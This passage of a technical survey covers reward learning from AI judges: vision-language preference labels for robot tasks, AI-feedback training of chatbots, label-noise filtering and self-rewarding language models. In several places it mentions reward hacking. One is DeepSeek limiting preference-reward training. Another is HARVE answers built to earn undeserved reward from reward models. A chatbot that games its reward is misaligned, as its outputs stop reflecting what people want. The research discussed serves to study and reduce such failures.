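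Müller and Kudenko chose models that run on a single graphics card because querying them thousands of times takes little compute. The table shows what a small VLM could do in 2026, and larger ones are probably more accurate. The test was also hard when the object was in the same place in both images, because the right answer then depended on which image had the robot's gripper closer to the object.

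### What one image leaves out

In the robot-arm tasks, Wang and colleagues made the robot invisible in the images so that the VLM would focus on the object. Without the robot, an image can't show whether the gripper is on the drawer's handle or far from it. Every image in an attempt looks the same until the drawer moves, so the learned reward can't guide the arm to the handle. They also started the gripper close to the object, which presumably made up for this.

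A still image also doesn't show speed. A pole that leans slightly to the left may be falling or swinging back up. Reinforcement learning can partly compensate for this, because the policy reads the full state from the simulator and learns which states lead to high rewards later. It can learn to avoid a fast-falling pole even if the image earns a high reward at that moment.

That doesn't help when the goal depends on what happened earlier. In one of Luu and colleagues' simulated kitchen tasks, the robot has to put an egg in the fridge, wait, and take it out again. The robot is holding the egg at both the beginning and the end, so a single image may not show whether it has done anything. For these tasks, they give the VLM a sequence of images together with the robot's actions, and ask it to describe each change before judging.

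### Discarding abstentions

The label −1 combines two different answers, "these are equally good" and "I can't tell". RL-VLM-F discards both. This keeps some guesses out of the data, but it also removes evidence that two images should get the same reward, which Motif kept by counting "None" as half a win for each side. Most of the remaining pairs differ greatly, so the network learns the rough order of the images but less about small differences between them. This may contribute to the dips along the expert's attempt. Luu and colleagues object that discarding pairs wastes queries, each of which included two images.

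In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) showed each pair of videos of a simulated walking figure to 50 people, who could answer either that the two were equally good or that they couldn't tell. The researchers kept the ties and dropped the pairs that most people couldn't judge. After the first round of labels, policies trained on these answers did better on all three tasks than policies trained on labels without ties from the task's own reward. The researchers attribute the difference to the ties.

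Tu and colleagues found the opposite with their robot arm, where ties made learning less efficient. The two results are compatible if people mostly called ties between attempts that were equally bad, while the LLM often called them because it had missed a difference. A prompt that offered "equal" and "can't tell" as separate answers would let the program treat the two cases differently, if the VLM could distinguish them.

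### Ratings and a more forgiving loss

Luu and colleagues avoid the problem by having the VLM rate one image or sequence at a time as bad, average or good, so that no query is wasted. To turn ratings into a reward, they rescale the network's output R to run from 0 to 1 and divide that range into bands, one per rating. The probability that an image with output R gets rating i is proportional to

exp(−(R − bᵢ)(R − bᵢ₊₁))

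where bᵢ and bᵢ₊₁ are the lower and upper limits of the band. The exponent is positive when R lies inside the band and negative outside it. A program sets the limits so that the bands contain the same shares of images as the VLM's ratings. Early in training almost every rating is "bad", and a batch with only one rating gives no useful limits, so Luu and colleagues make sure that each batch includes all the ratings.

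They also replace the cross-entropy loss. If P is the probability that the network gives to the judge's label, cross-entropy is −log P, while their loss, the mean absolute error, is proportional to 1 − P. It is easiest to see the difference with a comparison of two images, where the push on the gap between the rewards is 1 − P under cross-entropy and P(1 − P) under the absolute error:

| Probability the network gives to the label | Push under cross-entropy | Push under absolute error |
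| --- | --- | --- |
| 88% | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 12% | 0.88 | 0.11 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.01 |

Labels to which the network assigns a low probability affect training most under cross-entropy and very little under the absolute error. The absolute error therefore helps when those labels are the judge's mistakes, but not when the network itself is wrong. When the judge's answers are split, cross-entropy leads to a small gap between the rewards, but the absolute error keeps pushing the rewards apart in the majority's direction, so the size of the gap no longer reflects how divided the judge was.

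In tests on three robot-arm tasks, the new loss helped more than the balanced batches did. Assuming a fixed 10% rate of random errors, much as Christiano and colleagues did for people, did not help. The full method beat all the VLM-based baselines on six of seven groups of tasks. On a real robot, it opened a drawer in 60% of attempts, compared with 37% for a reward given only at the end of each demonstration and 23% for plain imitation.

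These results seem to contradict Wang and colleagues, who found that comparisons beat ratings on every task. One difference is the rating scale. Wang and colleagues asked for a number between 0 and 1, while Luu and colleagues used two to four named ratings, and four worked worse than two or three. Coarse labels also did better than finer scores in NetHack. The number of labels also differed. RL-VLM-F had only about 75 comparisons for each kitchen task and learned almost nothing.

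The absolute-error loss may not help with every kind of labeling error. Müller and Kudenko found that it did no better than cross-entropy on their comparisons, and they suggest that the cause was the judge's preference for the second image. Absolute error fits the majority label, and there is no majority when the labels for similar pairs are split evenly.

### Human labels for the doubtful pairs

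Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2025), in *Preference VLM*, pay for a limited number of human labels and try to spend them where they matter most. Their judge is LIV, a model similar to CLIP. It scores each image in two 50-step segments by its similarity to the task description, and the segment with the higher total wins. The program then checks how strongly the reward network disagrees with each label:

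- If the disagreement is small, it keeps the label.
- If the disagreement is very large, it reverses the label.
- If the disagreement is in between, the pair may go to a person.

Unlike self-alignment, this method treats a strong disagreement as the judge's mistake, because neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise wrong labels. The human labels also train two small layers added to LIV, so the judge improves along with the reward.

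On five robot-arm tasks, this method did as well with 1,000 human labels as a standard method did with 2,000. When Ghosh and colleagues started with a judge already adapted to a related task, such as using one adapted to closing a door to learn to close a drawer, 500 labels were enough.

Without any human labels, the same filter failed. The reward network had learned from the judge's labels, so it shared many of the judge's errors. The filter kept those errors and could reverse correct labels. Disagreement between a judge and a reward can reveal a mistake only if at least one of them has some independent information about the task. LIV is a much weaker judge than the VLMs that Wang and colleagues used, so this failure doesn't show that every VLM needs human labels.

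### A judge trained for the job

A VLM learns mostly from ordinary pictures and text, few of which show a robot arm failing to press a button. *VLP* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) trains a judge specifically for robot videos. It uses 45 simulated tasks, each with an existing program that solves it. Letting the program finish gives an expert attempt, stopping it after half of the stages gives a medium attempt, and random actions give a bad one. The correct order is known from how the videos were made, so nobody has to label them.

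On five tasks not seen in training, the judge agreed with labels from each task's own reward on 97.4% of pairs. This is far above the accuracy of the small general VLMs, but the test was easier because the attempts came in the same three levels of quality and from the same simulator as in training. It is unclear how well such a judge would rank ten mediocre attempts by a half-trained policy.

Policies trained on its labels succeeded in 71.0% of attempts on average, compared with 62.9% for policies trained on labels from the task's own reward. Each task used only 100 labels. On the button task, the two sets of labels agreed on 93% of pairs, so they differed on only about seven labels, yet success rose from 72.6% with the reward's labels to 90.1% with the others. Liu and colleagues think the task's reward may not represent the goal accurately, as Wang and colleagues suspected for the cube.

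### Using the judge only as a guide

Müller and Kudenko limit the damage that wrong labels can do instead of trying to correct them. Their policy earns a true reward of 1 for each step at the goal, and the VLM's preferences only add hints along the way. As in Lin and colleagues' potential-difference reward, the hint is a change in score:

reward = true reward + γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Here Φ is the fitted score, mapped to the range 0 to 0.9, and γ is the discount on later rewards, a number slightly below 1. If Φ is set to zero at the end of an attempt, the discounted hints again cancel out over the whole attempt, leaving only −Φ(first state). The policy can't change the first state, so the hints add the same total for every policy and don't change which policy is best. Wrong labels can slow the policy's learning, but they can't make the wrong behaviour optimal. Lin and colleagues'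 reward has no such guarantee because it contains no true reward.

On five tasks, including the button task, where accuracy was 59.4%, learning was faster with the hints than with the true reward alone. Adding RL-VLM-F's reward directly to the true reward interfered with learning on three of the five. The hints still helped slightly on the drawer and door tasks, where the labels were no better than chance.

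To test how accurate the labels need to be, Müller and Kudenko replaced the VLM with correct labels and flipped a fixed share of them at random. Learning became more efficient when at least about 60% of the labels were correct. Even with every label wrong, the policy eventually did better than with the true reward alone, perhaps because the hints made it explore more. Some of the gain with a real VLM may therefore not depend on whether its labels are correct.

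The drawback is that somebody has to supply a reliable test of success, as in self-alignment. For a task like folding cloth, recognising success from sensor readings may be almost as hard as the original problem.

### Dressing an arm

Venkataraman, Wang and colleagues used RL-VLM-F on a real robot that pulls a sleeve up a person's arm in *Real-World Offline Reinforcement Learning from Vision Language Model Feedback* (2024). Learning this by trial and error would be slow and risky, so they trained the policy offline, on 485 attempts recorded in an earlier study with people. GPT-4o labelled 4,000 pairs of images, but the reward network learned from 3D scans of the same scenes, so the two models had different inputs.

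The researchers tested the policy on a manikin and on a second robot's arm, stretched out to the side. On the manikin, it covered about 90% of the arm, as did a strong imitation method. On the robot arm, which was shaped very differently from the human arms in the recordings, it covered 83%, compared with 32% for imitation. The imitation policy kept moving forwards instead of following the forearm, and the garment often got stuck.

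This shows that the whole system works on a real robot, but not how much the learned reward contributed. In simulation, Venkataraman and colleagues also tried giving every recorded step the same reward. With recordings of a half-trained policy, the simulated robot opened the drawer 84% of the time with this constant reward and 85% with the learned one. The learned reward made a large difference only with recordings of random actions, raising the success rate from 19% to 91%. They did not report the same check for dressing, where the recordings came from a fairly competent policy.

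Most of the VLM's mistakes in the dressing task came from misreading the images. It sometimes missed that the robot was holding the garment and concluded that the person was already dressed, and once it described a hanger that wasn't there. Its comparisons were also unreliable when the two images were taken only moments apart, so Venkataraman and colleagues used only pairs separated by a minimum number of steps.

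### How much agreement a policy needs

Venkataraman and colleagues also flipped correct labels at random and measured how often the trained policy opened the drawer:

| Recordings | True reward | 25% of labels wrong | 50% wrong | 75% wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random actions | 99% | 99% | 51% | 0% |
| Half-trained policy | 95% | 52% | 16% | 1% |
| Expert policy | 99% | 99% | 99% | 92% |

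They conclude that the system is robust to 25% of labels being wrong, but on the half-trained policy's recordings these errors cut success almost in half. With expert recordings, the labels hardly matter, because almost anything the policy learns to copy will open the drawer. When half the labels are wrong, they contain no information, so the 51% success rate with random recordings also shows that a policy can succeed at this task by luck. How accurate the labels need to be depends on the task and the recordings.

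Earlier work with people supports the same conclusion. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), mistakes in 5% to 10% of labels had little effect on performance in most games but significantly reduced it in Montezuma's Revenge.

Metcalf and colleagues compared human labels with synthetic labels, which are computed from the task's own reward. For the same set of early attempts, the two agreed on 71% of pairs for standing, 75% for walking and 58% for running. The resulting policies were most alike for running, even though the labels agreed least there. Over the first 190,000 training steps, human and synthetic labels produced almost equally good policies on all three tasks.

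After the last round of labels, the policies diverged. The table gives their average return as a share of what a policy earns when it trains on the task's own reward:

| Task | Human labels, up to step 190,000 | Synthetic labels, up to step 190,000 | Human labels, afterwards | Synthetic labels, afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stand | 59% | 60% | 61% | 96% |
| Walk | 56% | 54% | 80% | 91% |
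| Run | 40% | 42% | 53% | 60% |

Metcalf and colleagues think that people could no longer guide the policy well once its attempts came close to the target behaviour. A rough sense of which attempt is better may be enough early on, but the last improvements depend on small differences. However, the comparison favours the synthetic labels, because the reward that produced them also measures success. A figure that walks in a way people like would still count as a failure if it scored low on that reward.

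People agreed with each other more in the late rounds than in the early ones, even though their labels had become less useful for training. Metcalf and colleagues also trained on only the 100 early pairs with the most agreement. This produced worse policies than 100 random pairs on standing (55% against 66%) and walking (56% against 87%), while the difference on running was within the normal variation between runs. The reward may not learn much from pairs that everyone agrees on because they are too obvious, which is a reason to be cautious about filters that keep only a judge's most consistent verdicts.

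## Chatbot reward models trained on AI preference labels

It is harder to check whether a chatbot's answer is helpful or harmless than whether a robot has opened a drawer. The answer's quality is usually a matter of judgement, so researchers have little except human opinion to compare an AI judge with. The learned reward for a chatbot, called a reward model, is normally a language model altered to take a prompt and an answer and output a single number.

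### Choosing by a written principle

Anthropic trained the chatbot in *Constitutional AI* in two stages. In the first, a helpful but not yet harmless model answered prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, criticised its own answers according to written principles, and rewrote them. Another model then learned to imitate the rewritten answers. The second stage was reinforcement learning, for which Anthropic produced preference labels as follows:

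1. The chatbot from the first stage writes two answers to a harmful prompt.
2. A program picks one of 16 principles at random and combines it with the conversation and the two answers into a multiple-choice question. One principle asks for the less harmful answer, the one that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".
3. The program reads off the probabilities that the judge gives to options A and B, and scales them to add up to 1.

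The label is this pair of probabilities, so a split of, for example, 70% to 30% leads to a limited gap between the two rewards, as in Lin and colleagues' method. Lin and colleagues had to repeat a question many times to get such a split, but here a single query provides it. The probabilities worked much better than labels that only named the winner. Anthropic's researchers suspect this is because the probabilities were fairly well calibrated, meaning that verdicts given at 70% were right about 70% of the time.

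This advantage disappeared when the judge wrote out its reasoning first. The reasoning made larger models more accurate, but it usually ended by naming a winner, which pushed the probabilities close to 0 or 1. Chatbots trained on these labels gave more extreme answers. Limiting the probabilities to between 20% and 80% helped slightly, and limiting them to between 40% and 60% helped more. The limit also prevents the runaway growth in the reward gap between two answers that unanimous verdicts can cause. However, it trains the reward model toward the same gap for every confident verdict, whether one answer is slightly less harmful than the other or far less.

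Drawing a principle at random for each pair also made the reward model more robust than using one principle throughout. With random draws, an oddly worded principle affects about one label in sixteen.

Anthropic combined 182,831 of these AI labels for harmlessness with 135,296 human labels for helpfulness and trained one reward model on both sets. Each label covers only one of the two qualities, so the trade-off between them depends on how the model combines the two sets.

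Crowdworkers found the resulting chatbot less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than chatbots trained only on human labels. With too much training, it became harsh or added boilerplate telling users that they were "valid, valued, and cared for". The comparison was not quite fair to the human labels, because Anthropic had collected them earlier, when labellers tended to reward evasive answers, while crowdworkers in the final test were told to prefer answers that explained the problem. Some of the improvement may therefore come from better instructions. Being able to change the instructions easily is still a practical advantage of AI labels, since a developer can rewrite a principle and relabel everything without hiring anyone.

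### AI labels against human labels

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) at Google made the missing direct comparison between reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) and from human feedback (RLHF). For each of three tasks, they fitted one reward model to existing human labels and another to an AI judge's labels for the same dataset, then trained a chatbot with each reward model. The judge was Google's PaLM 2 Large, and the chatbots and reward models used the smallest version of PaLM 2.

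| Task and measure | Chatbot trained with human labels | Chatbot trained with AI labels | Reward models' accuracy on new human labels (human-trained / AI-trained) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summarising Reddit posts: preferred to the starting model | 73% | 71% | 79.3% / 74.2% |
| Helpful dialogue: preferred to the starting model | 64% | 63% | 76.0% / 67.8% |
| Harmless dialogue: harmless answers | 76% | 88% | 72.1% / 69.7% |

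When people directly compared the chatbots trained with human and AI labels, they chose the AI-label one 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful dialogue, effectively a tie. In summarisation, much of the improvement over the starting model came from longer summaries, about 160 characters instead of 132. After correcting for length, the win rates against the starting model fell to 61% for human labels and 59% for AI labels.

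The reward models fitted to AI labels agreed less with people on every task, yet the chatbots trained with them were as good or better. Lee and colleagues also had the judge label summaries with two prompts. Labels from a short prompt matched human labels 76.1% of the time, and labels from a detailed prompt that also asked for reasoning matched 78.0%. However, the reward model fitted to the short-prompt labels agreed with people more often (77.9%) than the one fitted to the detailed-prompt labels (74.2%). People still preferred the chatbot trained with the detailed prompt 59% of the time, or 55% after the correction for length. Lee and colleagues warn that two chatbots are too few to generalise from, but the result is a reason not to choose a reward model by its agreement with human labels alone.

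Agreement between AI and human labels can also vary widely by type of prompt, which an average doesn't show. *HRLAIF* (2024) reports that AI labels were strongly consistent with human ones in some categories but fell notably short in others.

To reduce the effect of answer order, Lee and colleagues queried the judge about every pair twice, swapping the answers the second time. PaLM 2 Large chose the same position both times in 18% of pairs, nearly always the first. The smallest version did so in 56% of pairs, nearly always the second. Lee and colleagues then averaged the two sets of probabilities. If the judge gives 90% to whichever answer comes first, the average is 50% and the label is a tie. If it gives A 95% in the first position and 60% in the second, the average is 77.5%, so a preference stronger than the order effect survives. Tu and colleagues discarded such contradictory pairs in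 their robot tasks, but averaging keeps some information from pairs on which the judge has only a slight preference.

Averaging several samples of the judge's reasoning was less successful. With 16 samples per pair, agreement with people fell from 78.0% to between 76.2% and 72.8%, with larger drops for more random samples. The 78.0% figure came from the most likely reasoning at each step, so the extra samples may have been worse arguments. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI laboratory, found the opposite with a newer model. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), taking the majority of six votes raised the model's accuracy on RewardBench, a test of judges, from 87.0% to 89.6%.

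### Asking the judge during training

A developer can also skip the reward model and have the judge score each answer as the chatbot trains. In Lee and colleagues' version, the judge rates one answer from 1 to 10. The program reads the probability P(i) that the judge gives to each score i and computes the average:

score = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + 10 × P(10)

A judge that gives equal weight to 7 and 8 therefore produces a score of 7.5. The program rescales the score to between −1 and 1 and uses it as the reward.

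This removes the errors that come from training a reward model to copy the judge. The reward also can't become outdated, as Motif's could in NetHack, because it doesn't depend on answers collected before training.

Lee and colleagues tested direct training on summaries, with the smallest PaLM 2 model as the judge. In 60% of comparisons, or 56% after correcting for length, people preferred the directly trained chatbot to one trained on a reward model fitted to the same judge's labels. The researchers attribute the gain to avoiding a reward model that has to copy the judge's preferences and goes out of date as the chatbot changes.

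However, the judge's task also changed, from comparing two answers to scoring one. The reward model learned from the comparisons of a judge that chose the same position in 56% of pairs, and a judge that scores a single answer cannot favour a position. The fitted reward model also wasn't a bad copy of the judge. It agreed with human labels 66.4% of the time, compared with 62.7% for the judge itself, although the two figures come from different test sets. As with Lin and colleagues' maze scores, fitting may have averaged out some of the judge's errors. The gain could therefore come largely from asking the judge for single scores instead of comparisons.

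The main drawback of direct judging is the amount of computation it needs. The summarisation dataset has about 92,000 pairs, so labelling each in both orders takes about 184,000 verdicts. Direct judging had to score about 935,000 answers, because training went through roughly 117,000 posts eight times. A developer can also reuse the labels for another training run, while direct judging has to start again. In this experiment the judge was as small as the reward model, so each score took little computation. The difference grows when the judge is a much larger model or writes out its reasoning before each verdict.

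Reward models can have serious weaknesses of their own. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open reward models on pairs in which one answer was designed to earn undeserved reward. The models' average rates of preferring the better answer ranged from 67.5% to 84.1%. On one type of attack, which the paper calls hedge stripping, one model preferred the better answer only 21% of the time, far below chance. The largest model did worse than several smaller ones on most types of attack, so greater size didn't reliably help. The test did not include direct judges, so it doesn't show whether they would resist these attacks any better.

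### When ratings and comparisons disagree

Direct judging usually relies on ratings, while reward models are usually fitted to comparisons, so it matters whether ratings and comparisons agree. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) collected both for the same answers. Alpaca-7B, a small open model, wrote five answers to each of 5,200 instructions. GPT-3.5 Turbo rated each answer from 1 to 7 and separately compared pairs of answers, with the option of calling them equal. It compared each pair in both orders, and if its verdict changed with the order, the pair counted as equal. People also rated and compared a smaller sample.

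| Result for the same pair | GPT-3.5 Turbo (42,000 pairs) | People (500 pairs) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rating and comparison agree | 42.0% | 40.6% |
| Ratings are equal, but the comparison picks a winner | 29.7% | 27.5% |
| Ratings differ, but the comparison is a tie | 19.4% | 17.5% |
| Rating and comparison pick opposite winners | 8.9% | 14.2% |

Most of the conflicts involve a tie, but when both methods picked a winner, they still picked opposite ones 38% of the time for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 34% of the time for people. Ties are also so common that two unrelated sets of verdicts would have matched on about 38% of pairs for the model and 33% for people, and the actual agreement is only slightly higher.

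The answers were hard to tell apart. They all came from the same model, and GPT-3.5 Turbo rated most of them 5 or 6. Bansal and colleagues found that pairs with conflicting verdicts were closer in quality than the others. People also seem to look for different things when rating answers than when comparing them. In one example, those comparing the answers preferred the denser one, while those rating them marked it down for being dense. Some of the conflict between human ratings and comparisons comes from disagreement between people, who matched each other's comparisons only about 63% of the time.

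Two answers with equal ratings can still differ in quality. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), human labellers consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of the pairs that had equal helpfulness ratings.

Bansal and colleagues then fitted one reward model to GPT-3.5 Turbo's ratings and another to its comparisons, leaving out the ties. They had Alpaca write 64 answers to each new instruction and kept the one with the highest reward, instead of using reinforcement learning. People compared the results with answers from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model. Alpaca's ordinary answers won 33.9% of the time, those selected by the ratings model 39.2%, and those selected by the comparisons model 45.1%.

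When people rated the answers instead of comparing them, the comparisons model lost its advantage. The ratings model improved the win rate by 5 points and the comparisons model by about 4, which is no real difference on 553 instructions. The pattern was similar when GPT-3.5 Turbo evaluated the answers. Training on comparisons is therefore clearly better only if users' satisfaction resembles a comparison, and someone who reads a single answer from a chatbot is closer to a rater.

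### Rewards that ignore the question

A reward model can also give inconsistent scores even when its labels are sound. Shen, Chen and colleagues tested this in *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF* (2024), using pairs of similar questions that need different answers. For example, the reward model should score "Random Access Memory" above "Read-Only Memory" when the question is what RAM stands for, and do the reverse when the question is about ROM.

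Shen and colleagues fitted reward models to human labels for four kinds of text, including translations and answers from the question site Stack Exchange. The models chose the right answer for a question 53.6% of the time and the right question for an answer 49.4% of the time, both close to the 50% that guessing would give. People scored about 82% on both. Yet the same models scored 75.6% on an ordinary test of picking the better of two answers to one question.

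The training data probably explain the difference. Both answers in a training pair respond to the same prompt, so the network can often pick the winner by scoring the better-written answer higher, without assessing whether it fits the question. AI preference labels normally also compare answers to the same prompt, so reward models fitted to them may well have the same weakness, even if the judge makes no errors.

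To test whether this matters for the chatbot, Shen and colleagues trained one chatbot with a reward model that had extra training on pairs of similar questions, and another with the standard reward model. On 500 Stack Exchange questions, people preferred the first chatbot's answers 42.2% of the time and the second's 31.1%, and were unsure about the rest. They found 52% of the first chatbot's answers acceptable, compared with 44% of the second's. The first chatbot's answers were more useful but hardly more factual or relevant.

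This is good evidence that flaws in a reward model affect the chatbot, but weaker evidence that consistency itself was responsible, because the improved reward model had also seen extra training examples. Shen and colleagues also tried two methods for improving consistency without them. These methods raised the scores by only 4 to 5 points, and the researchers did not use them to train chatbots.

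### Where laboratories use AI labels

The experiments so far used models from 2022 to 2024. Since then, laboratories have increasingly trained LLMs on tasks with checkable answers. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of reward: fitted reward models, rules that check an answer, and LLM judges used directly. A laboratory can combine them in one training run.

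*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes such a combination in a large reasoning model. DeepSeek used rules to check answers to mathematics, coding and logic questions. For general questions, it trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. It trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of answers judged by DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek queried DeepSeek-V3 four times about each pair and randomised the order of the answers.

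The last round of reinforcement learning took 1,700 steps, but DeepSeek used the preference rewards only in the final 400 because more training on them could lead to reward hacking. During this round, the model's score rose from 62.1 to 87.6 on AlpacaEval 2.0 and from 75.6 to 92.3 on Arena-Hard, while its results in competition mathematics hardly changed. AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard both use an LLM judge, so the gains show that another AI model rated the answers more highly, but people may or may not have liked them as much.

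A small reward model is much faster than DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters and would have slowed each training step if it had judged the answers directly. DeepSeek could also use the reward model again in later experiments. Training it did not necessarily save queries, however. Judging 66,000 pairs four times each took 264,000 queries. If the batch size stayed at 512 answers, the final 400 training steps produced about 205,000 answers, and only some of them were to general questions.

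DeepSeek has also used a judge without a separate reward model, having DeepSeek-V3 vote on open-ended questions to provide feedback for its own training. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 likewise ranks its own answers. Both DeepSeek models date from around early 2025, several model generations ago. They are evidence that a major laboratory has used both approaches, but not of which is more common at the end of 2026.

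Anthropic published a new constitution for its model Claude in January 2026. In *Claude’s Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write that the document plays "a crucial role" in training. This doesn't show whether Anthropic still trains a separate reward model on AI verdicts based on written principles, as it did in 2022.

Two research projects use a judge directly. In *MatrixReward* (2026), training went through 2,560 prompts three times, and a chatbot wrote eight answers to each prompt on every pass. That makes 61,440 answers for the judge, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which is a manageable number for an open model. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) trains a model to write research reports, and its judge scores each report from 0 to 4 on one criterion at a time. Judging one criterion is easier than judging whether a whole report is good, but each criterion needs its own call, so a report with 20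 criteria would need 20 calls.

### Handling unreliable labels

Newer judges can be very sensitive to the order of the answers. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), one 7-billion-parameter judge scored 75.8% or 29.6% accuracy on the same test, depending on the order. The paper's own judge, which was trained with the order randomised, remained stable. *Writing-Zero* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured the first answer 60% of the time. That paper's own judge favoured the second answer at first, but gradually moved to choosing each position about half the time during reinforcement learning. This shows only that the judge no longer favoured one position overall, since random choices would also split evenly.

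Swapping the order of the answers doesn't fix labels that are wrong in both orders. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to find these by checking whether each label fits the labels of similar answers. They first estimated how common wrong labels are with Cleanlab, a program that flags labels likely to be wrong. It flagged 6% of the LLM-written labels in UltraFeedback, but 39% of the human labels in Anthropic's dialogue data and 48% in another human-labelled set. Lee and colleagues took the human labels for their two dialogue tasks from the Anthropic data, so some of the AI judge's apparent errors there may have been human errors. UltraFeedback's true error rate may be higher than 6%, because an LLM's mistakes may be too regular for Cleanlab to detect.

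Pan and colleagues' method, SelectiveRM, works with labels for single answers instead of pairs. A fixed language model turns the text of each example i into a list of numbers zᵢ, so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. In every training step, a program matches labelled examples with the reward model's current predictions at the lowest total cost, where

cost(i, j) = ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖² + loss(label of i, prediction for j)

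An example is easy to match if the reward model's prediction for some similar text agrees with the example's label. If about 20% of the labels are wrong, the program leaves out the 20% of examples that are hardest to match and trains the reward model on the rest.

To test this, Pan and colleagues flipped some of the labels in three datasets and measured the mean squared error on clean labels. Their method lowered it from ordinary training's 0.083 to 0.063 on HelpSteer, from 0.089 to 0.057 on PKU-SafeRLHF, and from 0.120 to 0.107 on UltraFeedback. Leaving out examples produced most of the gain, and comparing meanings added a little more. Chatbots trained on the filtered reward also did better on three safety tests, though the differences were mostly small. With Qwen2.5-7B, for example, the safety score on HarmBench rose from 0.727 to 0.745.

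These results are for mistakes that the researchers inserted, and an AI judge's own mistakes may be quite different. Like Lambert, *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) treats an AI judge's errors as a steady bias, for instance towards long or confident answers. If the judge overrates long answers everywhere, its labels for similar answers are consistent. The reward model learns to predict them, so its loss on them stays low and the filter keeps them. The filter might even discard the occasional label that doesn't reflect the bias. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their method may fail when errors are systematic.

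## Language models that rank their own answers

Most of the cases so far used separate models as the judge and the policy. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) used one model for both. It writes answers, scores them, and trains on its best and worst. A fixed reward model can't improve along with the chatbot, but they hoped that a model judging itself would become a better judge as it became a better chatbot.

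They first trained Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to judge an answer. Each round of self-rewarding training then had five steps:

1. A separate, fixed model writes new prompts.
2. The model in training writes four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model scores every answer from 0 to 5. It does this three times, and a program averages the scores.
4. The program pairs the answer with the highest score and the one with the lowest, and drops the pair if the scores are equal.
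5. Training raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one.

Over two rounds, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 9.9% to 15.4% and then 20.4%. GPT-4 judged the answers, which more than doubled in average length, and this may account for some of the gain. The researchers also preferred the later versions in a blind comparison on 50 prompts. The model's performance in mathematics improved very little. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) tries to fix this by having the model judge individual steps of its reasoning.

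The judge improved mostly before the self-rewarding rounds began. Training on the judging examples raised the model's agreement with human rankings from 65.1% of pairs to 78.7%, and the two rounds raised it to 80.4% and then 81.7%. Yuan and colleagues had kept only judging examples whose scores matched human rankings, so most of the improvement still came from human preferences.

The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) warns that a judge that stops improving limits the quality of the feedback and leads to reward hacking. It describes a later method, Meta-Rewarding, in which the model also grades its own judgements and trains on those grades.

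### The reward implied by a model's probabilities

Step 5 uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. DPO trains a chatbot on preference labels without fitting a separate reward model. It compares the model in training with a frozen copy, called the reference model, and defines

implicit reward = β × log(probability the trained model gives the answer / probability the reference model gives it)

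Both probabilities are for the same prompt, and β is a constant, often 0.1. The implicit reward is positive if training has made the answer more likely and negative if less likely. The full formula also has a term that depends only on the prompt, but it cancels when two answers to that prompt are compared. The DPO loss is the Bradley-Terry loss with implicit rewards in place of a reward model's output.

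A reward gap of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance of winning. With β = 0.1, that gap requires the winner's ratio of probabilities to be about 22,000 times the loser's. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so if the loser's probability stays the same, making each token of a 200-token winner about 5% more likely is enough.

A model trained with DPO provides two ways to judge answers. The first is its stated verdict, the output it gives when a prompt asks which answer is better or what score an answer deserves. The second is the implicit reward, which anyone can compute from the probabilities that the trained model and the reference model give an answer, without prompting for a verdict. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) uses a third signal, the log of the probability the model gives its own answer, so its theoretical guarantees don't apply directly to stated verdicts.

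### Checking each version against the one before

Wang, He and colleagues (*CREAM*, 2024) tried self-rewarding training on versions of Llama 3 and Llama 2 with about 7 billion parameters. The stated verdicts of models this size were too unreliable to train on. Llama 3's average accuracy on five sets of questions about science, social situations and mathematics fell from 80.2% to 77.6% after one round of training on its own stated verdicts, and to 77.2% after two. The researchers therefore ranked answers by implicit reward, with the starting model as the reference.

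The implicit reward almost always scores one answer higher, even when two answers are equally good. Training on the resulting labels teaches the model differences that don't exist, and that model then produces the next round's labels. CREAM tries to limit this by checking whether the previous version of the model would have ranked the answers the same way.

For each prompt, the current model writes five answers, and both versions rank them by implicit reward. The program computes Kendall's tau between the two rankings, averages it over all prompts, and converts it into a consistency rate:

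C = (tau + 1) / 2

When there are no ties, C is the share of pairs that both versions put in the same order. The program then takes the current model's best and worst answers and trains on them with

loss = −C log P − (1 − C) log(1 − P)

where P is the probability, computed from the implicit rewards, that the best answer beats the worst. Lin and colleagues' loss for repeated answers has the same form, with C here replacing the share of answers that preferred one state, so the best reward gap again shrinks to zero as C falls to 0.5. At C = 1 the loss is ordinary DPO.

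The table shows Llama 3's average accuracy on the five sets of questions:

| | Ordinary self-rewarding | CREAM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before self-rewarding | 80.2% | 80.2% |
| After round 1 | 81.0% | 81.7% |
| After round 2 | 80.7% | 83.4% |
| After round 3 | 79.3% | 83.7% |
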